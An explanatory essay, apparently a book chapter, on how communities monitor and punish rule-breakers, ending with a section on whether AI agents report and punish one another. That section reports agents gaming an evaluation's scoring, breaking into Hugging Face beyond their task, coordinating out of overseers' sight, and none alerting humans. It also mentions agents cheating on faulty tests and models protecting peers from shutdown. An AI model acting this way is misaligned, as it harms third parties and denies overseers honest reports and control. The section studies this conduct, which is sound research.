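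Light penalties for first offenses have drawbacks. A hundred households that each break the rules once could ruin a pasture. The village also has to recognize repeat offenders, which is easy with neighbors but not with people who can come back under another name. Some offenses do too much harm to be treated lightly even once. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes was so strong that nobody trusted even the guards, so all the adult men patrolled together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

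Hardship can also make enforcers lenient. In Yamanoka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone sneaked into the forest to cut trees that were too large or to use forbidden tools. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they sympathized and were confident that the trouble would pass. The villagers took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived.

Such restraint is not guaranteed. In *When needs change norms*, Suri, Börner and colleagues (2026) had 162 smallholders in rural Ethiopia play a game in which they decided how many trees to cut from a community forest. A loss of income undermined the cooperation that social norms had sustained. Yamanoka's inspectors were probably right about their neighbors, but a village that copied their leniency without knowing its people as well would take a considerable risk.

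### From successful villages to causes

Ostrom chose these villages because their institutions had lasted. Their survival alone does not show that monitoring and graduated sanctions were the reason, since villages that failed might have had the same rules. She did compare them with failures, and later researchers have added many more cases.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of her principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, and much of the criticism therefore came from abstract arguments about the principles.

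They also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones, and the association was statistically significant for both monitoring and graduated sanctions.

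This evidence is decent support for a list that Ostrom herself called speculative, but it is a correlation. Many case studies did not mention every principle, so Cox and colleagues had to leave those entries blank. A researcher who visits a thriving forest may look harder for the rules that explain it. Trust may also explain the correlation, because members who already trust one another will find it easier both to preserve a forest and to agree on fines.

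*Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* applied the principles to five much larger cases, including the Rhine, the ozone layer and Atlantic bluefin tuna. Some of the principles fared worse than others, but it found support for monitoring and sanctions. With only five cases, this is at best suggestive evidence that both are useful beyond villages.

Forests allow better comparisons because many groups manage similar ones. In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom (2005) compared 178 groups of forest users. Forests were in better condition where the group regularly monitored compliance with its rules and punished violations, whether or not the group was formally organized, had strong social ties or depended heavily on the forest. This makes it less likely that regular enforcement is merely a sign of a close-knit community. It doesn't rule out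 reverse causation, since people may take more trouble to guard a forest that is still in good condition.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied the members of 49 groups in Ethiopia. The groups were under a program that, as *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital* explains, gave groups of Arsi Oromo people secure rights to their forests. Livestock had been grazing there without restriction and destroying the young trees.

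Rustagi and colleagues used an experimental game to identify which group members were conditional cooperators. They then asked people how much monitoring they did and measured the state of the forests. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways these members got others to cooperate. This closely fits Ostrom's account of the conditional promise. Because the researchers measured cooperativeness in a game, they did not have to infer it from the state of the forest, but years of successful management could still have made people more cooperative.

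How the enforcer punishes also matters. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) ran an experiment in which leaders of forest-management groups could punish members. Groups whose leaders punished in ways that promoted equality and efficiency had forests in better condition, while those whose leaders punished indiscriminately had forests in worse condition.

Experimenters can get closer to causes by deciding which groups may impose fines. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner built a common-pool resource in the laboratory. Eight players each divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, and a shared resource. If the group put in $X$ tokens altogether, the resource paid out

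$$23X - 0.25X^2,$$

which the players divided in proportion to what each had put in. Compared with the safe investment, the group therefore gained $18X - 0.25X^2$. This is greatest, at 324, when the group puts in 36 tokens. But a selfish player ignores the fact that each token she adds lowers the return on everyone else's. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, or 64 altogether, and the gain falls to 128, about 40% of the maximum.

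The table gives the results for players with 25 tokens each, as a percentage of the maximum gain.

| Conditions | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% | 55% |
| One discussion, with fines | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, group chose not to have fines | 56% | 56% |

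Players who could fine but not talk overused the resource less than before, yet ended up poorer because they spent so much on fining each other. Some fines seem to have been blind revenge. Discussion alone helped much more. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best, and they hardly needed the fines. They had agreed on how much each player could take, so everyone knew what counted as a violation.

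The last two rows are weaker evidence than the rest because those groups chose whether to have fines, and players who vote for fines may already be more determined to cooperate. The sample is also small, since only a handful of groups had that choice.

van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, separated the two questions. Their players also shared a common-pool resource and could punish one another, under either graduated or strict sanctions. In some groups the experimenters decided which kind to use, and in others the players chose. The results supported graduated sanctions. This is the most direct evidence that starting small can itself help, since nothing in the comparison depends on which communities happened to survive. It doesn't tell us how large the effect would be among people who have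 known each other all their lives.

### Outsiders and the well connected

The lasting cases have a good deal in common besides their rules. The same families stay for generations and expect their children to inherit the land. Most users have a say in the rules and can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government lets them do both. Ostrom also notes that none of these groups was sharply divided by wealth, skill or ethnicity. These conditions make an offender dependent on his neighbors' goodwill, and a small fine is much more effective against someone who needs that goodwill.

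Even these villages treated some offenders with care. A detective in Hirano once found about thirty people cutting poles on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They thought that the headman had set the opening day too late and that they would lose their vegetables if they waited. Their penalty was a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake.

Local enforcement tends to fail where offenders have little need of the community. In the 1970s the Turkish government encouraged some fishers in Bodrum to build large trawlers. It rarely enforced a rule requiring trawlers to stay at least three miles from shore, which infuriated fishers with small boats. A fishing cooperative tried to settle the conflict but had disappeared by 1983. By then six groups with different interests were competing for the same fish, and fishers with larger boats could no longer make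 a living there.

On the Kirindi Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, officials stopped trying to enforce the rules against water theft. Officials called *vel vidanes* had once received a share of the crop, which gave them a reason to see that water reached the fields, though some favored the big landowners. In 1958 the government replaced them with elected secretaries who had weaker powers and were paid from a fixed charge per acre. By the mid-1970s farmers had reported 200 cases of stolen water, and nobody had officially pursued any of them. Several secretaries admitted that they did not prosecute water thieves, although they regularly prosecuted farmers who hadn't paid the charge. They behaved like the leaders in Ozono and colleagues' experiment who fined only the followers who failed to support them.

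Large landowners there could also count on political friends to protect them. Elsewhere in Sri Lanka, two young irrigation officials said they did not stop blatant offenses because they feared assault.

The fishers of Mawelle, also in Sri Lanka, were better organized. They took turns launching large nets from the beach, in a complicated order that they almost never disputed. The beach could efficiently support 20 or 30 nets, but population growth and rising fish prices had pushed the number above 80 by the early 1960s. Most fishers wanted a limit, but then a businessman called David Mahattea persuaded a member of parliament to help him register new nets. A rival did the same, and 24 more nets joined the queue.

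The fishers found a way to keep the new nets out. One family had shares in both net 84 and net 1. When its turn came with net 84, it launched net 1 instead, which restarted the sequence before the new nets could begin. The family gave up one turn but got another early, so it lost little by doing this for everyone.

The trick worked twice. In 1966 the newcomers launched net 85 at the same time as net 1, and a brawl broke out at sea. Mahattea had warned the police in advance, and three jeep-loads of armed officers arrived to prevent a riot. They stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

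## When the rule-breaker is stronger than any single enforcer

The fishers of Mawelle could enforce their rule with little effort, but they lost because their opponent could summon armed police. In the four-player game, Ann can always cancel Dan's gain by paying 4 tokens. But if Dan were strong enough to ignore her fine and punish her in return, she would bear both losses without stopping him. He would stop only if enough people punished him at the same time.

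In Baum and Richerson's experiment, canceling a free rider's gain took four fines, but a player whose fine fell short lost only the fee for imposing it. When the offender is strong, a punisher who fails loses much more than one who succeeds.

### Six out of ten

Suppose ten fishers with small boats, including Ann, want to keep Dan's trawler out of their bay. If at least six of them block the entrance, Dan gives up and each of the ten gains 3, including those who stayed at home. Each participant also loses 1 from missing a day's fishing. If fewer than six turn up, Dan forces his way through and each participant loses 5 in time and torn nets.

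| How many of the other nine block the bay | Ann's result if she joins | Ann's result if she stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five | −5 | 0 |
| Exactly five | 2 | 0 |
| Six or more | 2 | 3 |

Two outcomes are stable. In the first, nobody blocks the bay, because anyone who tried it alone would lose 5. In the second, exactly six people block it. Each of them ends with 2 and would have nothing if she went home, while the other four have 3 each and no reason to join. No other number is stable, because each participant loses 5 if there are five or fewer and would do better at home if there are seven or more.

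There are 210 ways to choose six fishers out of ten, and Ann may not know whether she is one of the six. Let $P$ be the probability that exactly five of the others turn up, $L$ the probability that fewer do, and $M$ the probability that more do. She gains by joining if

$$2P > 5L + M.$$

If she is sure that at least five others will come, she should join only if the chance of being the decisive sixth is above one third. If she is sure that at most five others will come, that chance must be above five-sevenths, or about 71%.

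Those figures are hard to reach. If the other nine decide independently and are all equally likely to come, the chance that exactly five do is at most 26%. Ann therefore stays at home, and so do the others if they reason the same way. Selfish people who can't talk to each other never punish in this case, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma they sometimes do.

It would help a great deal if each fisher could sign a pledge that binds her only if at least six people sign. Signing then commits her to nothing if too few others join, so Ann should sign if $2P > M$. If the ten fishers are alike and decide independently, each signs about 60% of the time, and they reach six about 65% of the time. They no longer have to fear joining a failed effort, but each is still tempted to let six others sign.

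Dan can also pay people to stay away. Suppose six fishers have agreed to block the bay, and he offers Carol, one of the six, 2.1 to stay at home. She expected to end up with 2, so she accepts, and the other five are too few to stop him. Dan has paid 2.1 to prevent an outcome that would have been worth 24 to the ten fishers after costs.

One of the four who had planned to stay at home could take Carol's place, and he would gain 2 by doing so if he heard about the bribe in time. To be certain of getting through, Dan would have to bribe five of the ten fishers. At the same price, that would cost him 10.5, still less than half of what the fishers lose. He might pay less, because a fisher who believes that five others have already sold out expects the blockade to fail and will take any offer.

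### Waiting for a quorum

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modeled this kind of conditional commitment in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. Groups of 18 stay together for 25 periods on average. In the first period, members who are willing to punish give up some of their payoff to signal it, and they punish defectors only if enough others have signaled too. If too few have, they defect like everyone else and lose only what they gave up to signal. After a round of punishment, defectors contribute.

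Each punisher also pays less as more people punish. In the main example, if contributing costs 1 token, it yields 2 for the whole group, signaling costs 1.5, and the fine is 1.5. A lone punisher pays 1.5 per defector. When several people punish, each pays 1.5 divided by the square of their number, so two punishers pay about 0.38 each and four pay about 0.09 each.

By these numbers, four punishers facing 14 defectors each lose about 3.5 tokens in the first period and then gain about 0.6 in each of the remaining 24. Two punishers facing 16 defectors each lose more than 8 tokens and then gain only about 0.1 a period, so they never recover their losses.

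As in the bay, a punisher gains from punishing only when the group would fall short of the quorum without her, because cooperation would then end if she stopped. If the group has two more punishers than the quorum requires, any one of them could stop, save her fees and still benefit from what the others contribute. Punishers and non-punishers therefore settle into a mix in which both do equally well.

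Boyd and colleagues then added second-order free riders, who never punish but contribute when enough others signal. These free riders replaced the other non-punishers, but the share of punishers stayed about the same. Signaling has to require a large sacrifice, though, or people would gain by signaling and then leaving the punishing to the rest.

Punishment is harder to establish when punishers are rare, because a rare punisher is usually the only one in her group and gives up some of her payoff to send a signal that nobody answers. Punishers could spread from small numbers when a contribution of 1 yielded 4, the quorum was no more than four, and group members were slightly related, about as closely as geneticists estimate for bands of foragers. The model also has no process that raises the quorum over time, so a group that has learned to act in fours would have trouble with an offender who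 takes six people to stop.

The quorum fits ethnographic work that Boyd and colleagues cite, in which people first gossip, find out whether most of the group thinks punishment is legitimate and likely to work, and then act together. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues made this point in their reply to Guala, *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*.

The falling cost of punishing depends on the assumption that a badly outnumbered offender can't do the punishers much harm. That is reasonable for a villager who shirks his share of the work, but much less so for a ruler with an army. The model also allows only cooperators to punish together. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports that the strategy no longer spreads once defectors can punish too.

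### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

All ten fishers know that Dan's trawler is breaking the rule, but citizens often disagree about whether their government has done anything wrong. If half of them see a new tax as theft and the other half as ordinary government, the first half will resist alone and lose.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyzed the protection of rights as a coordination problem. Officials have an interest in respecting limits on their power when they expect citizens to resist violations together. But because citizens are in different positions, he thought they were unlikely to agree on those limits without help. A constitution or a pact between elites can define the limits for them.

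Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, worked out what such a line must be like. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who sometimes gains by hurting a buyer. If one buyer refuses to trade for a period, that doesn't deter the seller, but a boycott by both does. Each buyer has a view of what counts as cheating that nobody else can observe, so although both see everything the seller does, neither can tell whether the other will regard it as grounds for a boycott.

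The buyers need a public source that classifies the seller's conduct, and each must know that the other relies on it too. It could be a court or a single respected person, such as the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. It needs no official force behind it, because the buyers do the punishing. But the classifications must be clear, stable and general enough for a buyer to predict how they will apply to new cases. A buyer who joins a boycott gives something up now and benefits only if the same rules protect her later.

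Each buyer will also take part only if the public rules match her own view often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast infer that a workable system can't ignore either buyer. They call this universality, but note that it covers only people whose help is needed for enforcement. With ten enforcers and a quorum of six, a rule could leave four people unprotected and still have enough support. Like Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategy, the theory explains how a rule can last without showing that it is fair.

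Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king and limited the crown's powers. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) rejects the view that clever institutions solved a coordination problem between rival elites. It instead credits the rise of commercial agriculture, which produced landowners whose incomes did not depend on royal favor. The two accounts conflict as history, but both could help explain enforcement, since people need a publicly known limit to recognize when to act together and are harder to bribe if they have an independent income.

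### Divide and rule

A ruler with money can do to citizens what Dan did to the fishers. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier asked how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, could enrich themselves for decades while impoverishing nearly everyone else. Citizens have to cooperate to remove such a ruler. In the model, whenever a group proposes removing him, he taxes that group heavily and gives the proceeds to those whose support it needs.

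The ten fishers show how cheap this can be. Suppose Dan now rules the bay, and Ann proposes a blockade. She needs five of the other nine to join her. If Dan pays five of them 2.1 each, only four are left. He takes the 10.5 from Ann, so the bribes cost him nothing. If Ann sees this coming, she never makes the proposal, and Dan never has to bribe or fine anyone. An outsider would see no repression and might conclude that the fishers were content. (Gächter made the same point about peaceful villages.)

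Acemoglu and colleagues point out that such a ruler does better when he has foreign aid or oil money to pay people with, and when his opponents care mostly about the present.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, describe a smaller version of this problem, based on Weingast's work, with one leader and two citizens. Suppose the leader takes 6 from Ann. Half of it is lost, he gives 1 to Ben, and he keeps 2. Ann and Ben can stop him only if both challenge him, and a challenge costs each of them 1 whether or not it works. In a single round, a selfish Ben keeps his share and does nothing, so Ann has no reason to challenge either. If the leader takes 6 from each of them, both would gain from resisting together, but each will resist only if they expect the other to.

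Weingast's answer was repetition. Suppose everyone expects that once a transgression goes unchallenged, the leader will take from both citizens in every later round and neither will resist. By standing up for Ann, Ben gives up his share of 1 and pays 1 for the challenge. In return he avoids losing 6 in every later round. With $\delta$ again as the probability of another round, this is worth it if

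$$\frac{6\,\delta}{1-\delta} > 2, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

But repetition also helps the leader, who can make Ben the next victim if he sides with Ann and leave him alone if he doesn't. Even if Ben dislikes what is happening to Ann enough to give up his share, he may hesitate because he doesn't know whether she would do the same for him. Cason and Mui show that this uncertainty can keep even public-spirited citizens from resisting.

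### Collective resistance in the laboratory

Students have played this game in several experiments, with the players labeled Persons 1, 2 and 3 and no mention of rulers or victims. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), leaders held back in only 7% of cases when the other two players couldn't communicate. When those two could send each other nonbinding messages about their plans, the figure rose to between 25% and 37%. If the leader could read the messages, the other two changed what they wrote, and the leader used the messages to choose a victim.

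The later experiment added repetition. Counting some of the earlier sessions, it had 522 participants, most of whom played about 50 rounds. The table shows how often leaders took from at least one of the others in the later rounds.

| | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Below 45% |

Messages between people who might never meet again helped about as much as 50 rounds with the same people. Repetition alone made no significant difference when groups stayed together for eight rounds on average, with no fixed last round.

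Leaders quickly learned to divide the other two players. In the first ten rounds, leaders who took from both met joint resistance 69% of the time. After that, in more than 95% of transgressions, the leader took from one player and bribed the bystander. Resisting was risky for the bystander. Among the eight-round games, there were nine in which the leader singled out one victim in the first round and only the bystander resisted. In eight of those nine, the leader made that bystander the next victim.

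In some sessions, the computer shuffled the two citizens' labels every round so the leader could not tell who had defied him. Bystanders then resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Only the leader's ability to single people out had changed, so fear of becoming the next victim must explain much of the reluctance to resist, but not all of it, since about 70% of bystanders still kept their share.

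The bystander's promise to resist mattered more than the victim's. When only the victim announced that she would resist, the two resisted together no more than 4% of the time. When both announced it, they resisted together between 48% and 70% of the time. This makes sense, because everyone already knows what the victim wants.

Free conversation helps more than a choice between two preset messages. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when players could write freely. Real enforcers are often firms or agencies rather than individuals. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), leaders took from the others just as often when groups made each decision, and the others resisted just as often.

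In these games, only two people need to agree, and the leader can take no more than 6 from each. With a quorum of six out of ten, there are more people to persuade and to bribe, so the laboratory rates are probably higher than those in larger groups. A real ruler can also restrict communication. Cason and Mui mention a Chinese rule that required people to register under their real names before posting on microblogs.

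### Unequal power and serious violations

Inequality doesn't always weaken punishment. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace ran a public goods game in which some players' fines took more from the target than others' did. When the average power to punish was the same, groups with unequal power cooperated about as much as groups with equal power and were just as well off. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more.

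This is reassuring about groups in which some enforcers are stronger than others, but it is weak evidence about Dan and his trawler. The strong players could not drive anyone out of the game, and they had no reason to expect to free ride safely because several other people could still fine them.

A two-player game is closer to the case of one strong offender and one weak enforcer. Jonathan Bone, Brian Wallace, Redouan Bshary and Nichola Raihani (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if the other player had cooperated. Punishing them did not increase cooperation further, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

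People may be least willing to confront the offenders who do the most damage. Many theories of punishment assume that people punish worse violations more, and in the Zurich experiments they did. But in those experiments, fining someone who had kept 20 tokens was no more dangerous than fining someone who had kept 5.

In a 2016 field experiment by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, actors littered in front of strangers in a milder or a more serious way. The strangers were no more likely to confront the serious offenders than the milder ones. Their greater worry about retaliation may have cancelled out their greater disapproval.

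Fear can't fully explain this, however. In some trials, bystanders could withhold help from the litterer, which is much safer than arguing with him, but they didn't do that more often after the worse violation either. Perhaps they cared whether he had broken the rule and not by how much. A litterer also has far less power than a ruler, and the two offenses differed much less than stealing a bucket of water differs from draining a canal.

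Still, flat punishment can deter small violations but not large ones. Suppose a violation that gains the offender 1 and one that gains him 10 both carry a 10% chance of a penalty worth 20. The expected penalty is 2 in each case, so he avoids the small violation and commits the large one.

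## Whether AI agents report and punish one another

A commuter who confronts a litterer risks an angry scene, and a fisher who blocks a trawler risks torn nets. An AI agent is a language model (a program that writes text in response to instructions) with tools that let it carry out tasks by itself. It has much less to lose because it has no body to hurt and no neighbors to fall out with. If people let rule-breakers off mainly because punishing them brings losses and danger, AI agents might be better enforcers than people.

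So far, AI agents mostly haven't reported or punished one another. This is seldom because each agent leaves the cost of punishing to the others, which is one of five reasons a violation can go unpunished. The other four are that nobody knows who should act, that bystanders fear retaliation, that they don't want to punish or don't think it is their job, and that they haven't noticed the violation. Several experiments and one serious incident suggest which reasons apply to AI agents.

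### Games with fines and rewards

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a public goods game between January and March 2025. In each game, seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with the same endowment, multiplier and price for a fine as in the four-player game. Every round, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could fine and reward one another or one whose members could not. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1. The table compares six of the models with people in a similar experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006).

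| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0.06 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0.50 | 14.9 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 100% | 0.71 | 11.1 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 | 5.4 |

An agent can choose the group with sanctions without paying for any, since it can leave the fining to the other six. But the Llama agents had little to punish. None ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and 92% of their contributions were 15 or more.

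GPT-4o is a better test, because nearly half of its agents' contributions were below 15 tokens and they still imposed practically no fines compared with rewards. Saving tokens can't explain the preference, since a reward costs the giver as much as a fine does. It can even be the more expensive policy, because in a group where most members contribute there are more of them to reward than to punish. All the models favored rewards, which looks more like an unwillingness to punish than an unwillingness to pay. (The ratios don't show how much each agent spent, so some may still have left the rewarding to others.)

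The o1-mini agents came closest to ordinary selfishness, contributing 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and mostly avoiding the group with sanctions. One explained that without sanctions "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is first-order free riding, and it is little evidence of whether the same agent would let others pay for enforcement. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the agents now in use may behave quite differently.

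*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) tested how fines affect contributions among copies of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in six sizes. The models played ten rounds in groups of four, with the same returns and the same price for a fine as Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan. The option to fine lowered their contributions in the last round by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas among people it raises them by about 12 tokens.

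Part of the difference arises because people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens per round when nobody can fine, and fines can prevent that decline. The models' contributions rose slightly without fines, but they could have risen further, since the models were contributing between 8 and 16 tokens out of 20 by the last round.

The models did impose fines, but often on the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were also punished more, while the largest model mostly fined low contributors. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because agents that had just been fined were hardly more likely to fine others in the next round. Teo treats the targeting as a tentative finding, since it changed with model size and the wording of the instructions. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to fine, so the agents may have punished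 more than it recorded. The five reasons explain why punishment is missing, so none of them fits agents that punish the wrong players. A group of these agents would pay for enforcement without getting cooperation in return.

In an earlier experiment, *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Ilya Horiguchi, Takahide Yoshida and Takashi Ikegami (2024) tested whether language models would develop the metanorms of Axelrod's model. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, report that the agents came to punish those who failed to punish defectors. When the instructions made agents very bold and very vengeful, however, two of ten runs ended with nearly every agent cheating and with punishment for anyone who punished cheats. The other agents apparently saw the punishers as disruptive. These two runs fit Boyd and Richerson's prediction that punishment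 could sustain almost any behavior, in this case cheating.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied agents that could give resources to one another and could also give up some of their own to punish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and ended up somewhat better off, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources.

Anagnou and Salge object that in games like these the experimenter tells the agents what is at stake. An agent that reads a description of payoffs, or an instruction to maximize its score, may choose the action that scores highest, or act as people in its training data did in similar games. Outside the laboratory, agents don't receive points for reporting one another.

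### Expecting other people to punish

Models seem to predict correctly that people punish rule-breakers, but if anything they overestimate how much. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 450 everyday violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. It asked 871 Americans and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how onlookers would and should react.

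People expected an onlooker to do nothing 22% of the time if the offender was a relative or close friend, 38% for a coworker or acquaintance, and 60% for a stranger. All six models predicted sanctions in cases where people expected inaction, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers. When asked what onlookers should do rather than what they would do, the models tended to switch from predicting gossip to recommending open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

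These predictions were about people and don't show what a model would do if it saw another agent misbehave. But they make it unlikely that AI agents stay silent because they don't know that bystanders sometimes object. An agent that overestimates how ready other people are to step in might also have less reason to step in itself, as in the volunteer's dilemma, though Rai and colleagues did not test this.

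### Silence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and were looking for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

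METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identified between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to what other agents were doing, but none of them did. The finding comes from a search of about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

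Ignorance can't explain the agents' silence. Agents often remarked that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to stay away from it. The investigators also mention no agent that kept quiet for fear of retaliation.

The few agents that considered raising an alert dropped the idea for other reasons. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Some saw no way to do it. One of them wondered whether it could notify anyone and noted that there was no user to tell. Others told the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One of these had come across a private key in some records and called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

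"Not my task" is plainly the fourth reason. Price and colleagues count only people who could have helped at a reasonable cost as free riders, so by their definition an agent with no way to reach a human isn't one. But METR found that the agents didn't look for a way to reach a human, even when they remarked that they lacked one, though they spent days searching for ways around other obstacles. They don't seem to have thought that finding someone to tell was worth the effort.

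A second-order free rider would still be glad if someone else fined Dan. The Hugging Face agents were more like Dan's accomplices than like bystanders avoiding a fee, because they lost nothing when another agent broke in, and many hoped to learn something from it that would help them pass. Most of them would probably have had no reason to accept even if somebody had offered to send an alert for them.

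The agents were also willing to make sacrifices for one another. Their effort to trick the scoring was a kind of public good, since any agent could use what the others discovered. The investigators considered whether agents were free riding by working on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the shared work, but did not notice any doing so. Agents passed on their findings as their runs were about to end, when they could get nothing back. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances. One agent promised to carry out an irreversible test and then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds, and the first agent appears to have agreed, citing fairness among its reasons.

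The volunteers sometimes had little to lose. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, and one that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent dropped a risky experiment because it might fail its own task. Even so, agents that took such trouble for their peers are very unlikely to have stayed silent just to avoid writing a message.

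The evidence that agents stayed silent out of loyalty is more indirect. The investigators' account describes no agent that refused to report because it did not want to betray the others. When the investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, it classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The apparent loyalty may partly be conformity, the tendency to copy the majority that Henrich and Boyd built into their model. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training may also have contributed, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. In 2026, researchers also described "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other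 models from being shut down.

The agents did restrain one another, using conventions they had developed for putting work on hold and vetoing plans. One agent asked whether it could use access that the group had obtained improperly to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Other agents ignored holds, or announced a plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. So these agents could object to misconduct and act on an objection, but they addressed their objections to each other.

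The size of the group didn't help either. In the volunteer's dilemma, large human groups often succeed because a few people are eager to volunteer. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance of none doing it would have been about six in a million. But the agents were not independent, since about 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single model. Teo found a similar lack of variety in games, where copies of one model clustered around the same choice while people's choices were more spread out. If an agent doesn't think of reporting, a thousand copies of it may be no more likely to report than ten.

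The details are somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied on another AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators caught the model making mistakes and describing misconduct too charitably. The reasons for not alerting humans come from its summary of a handful of cases. The transcripts also cover only agents that had come into contact with the board, so they would miss an agent that noticed something wrong elsewhere and reported it.

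### When a human might be reading

The Hugging Face agents had no obvious person to tell. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) told half of their teams of agents that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. They put 1,260 agents into teams of three copies of the same model, using seven models in all. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. All the agents were instructed not to discuss their tasks.

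Agents that knew about the auditor posted in the chat more often than the others (6.3% compared with 3.2%), although Ozer and colleagues had expected the auditor to discourage forbidden talk. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 were addressed to "the team lead". DeepSeek V4 Pro agents posted often whether or not they knew about the auditor. Among the other six models, 16 agents that knew about the auditor posted, compared with only one that didn't know.

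Perhaps these agents inferred from the mention of an auditor that someone who could do something about the test would see what they wrote. If so, they had the route that the Hugging Face agents said they lacked. A simpler possibility is that the extra sentence drew their attention to the chat. Still, more than nine in ten of the agents that knew about the auditor posted nothing.

Reporting a faulty test does not accuse a teammate. To see whether agents would report a colleague, Ozer and colleagues added a fourth teammate whose behavior they controlled. In a third of the teams, this teammate said in the chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. Each agent already had to write a final report to its user, so reporting the cheating would have taken one more sentence, and the teammate could not retaliate.

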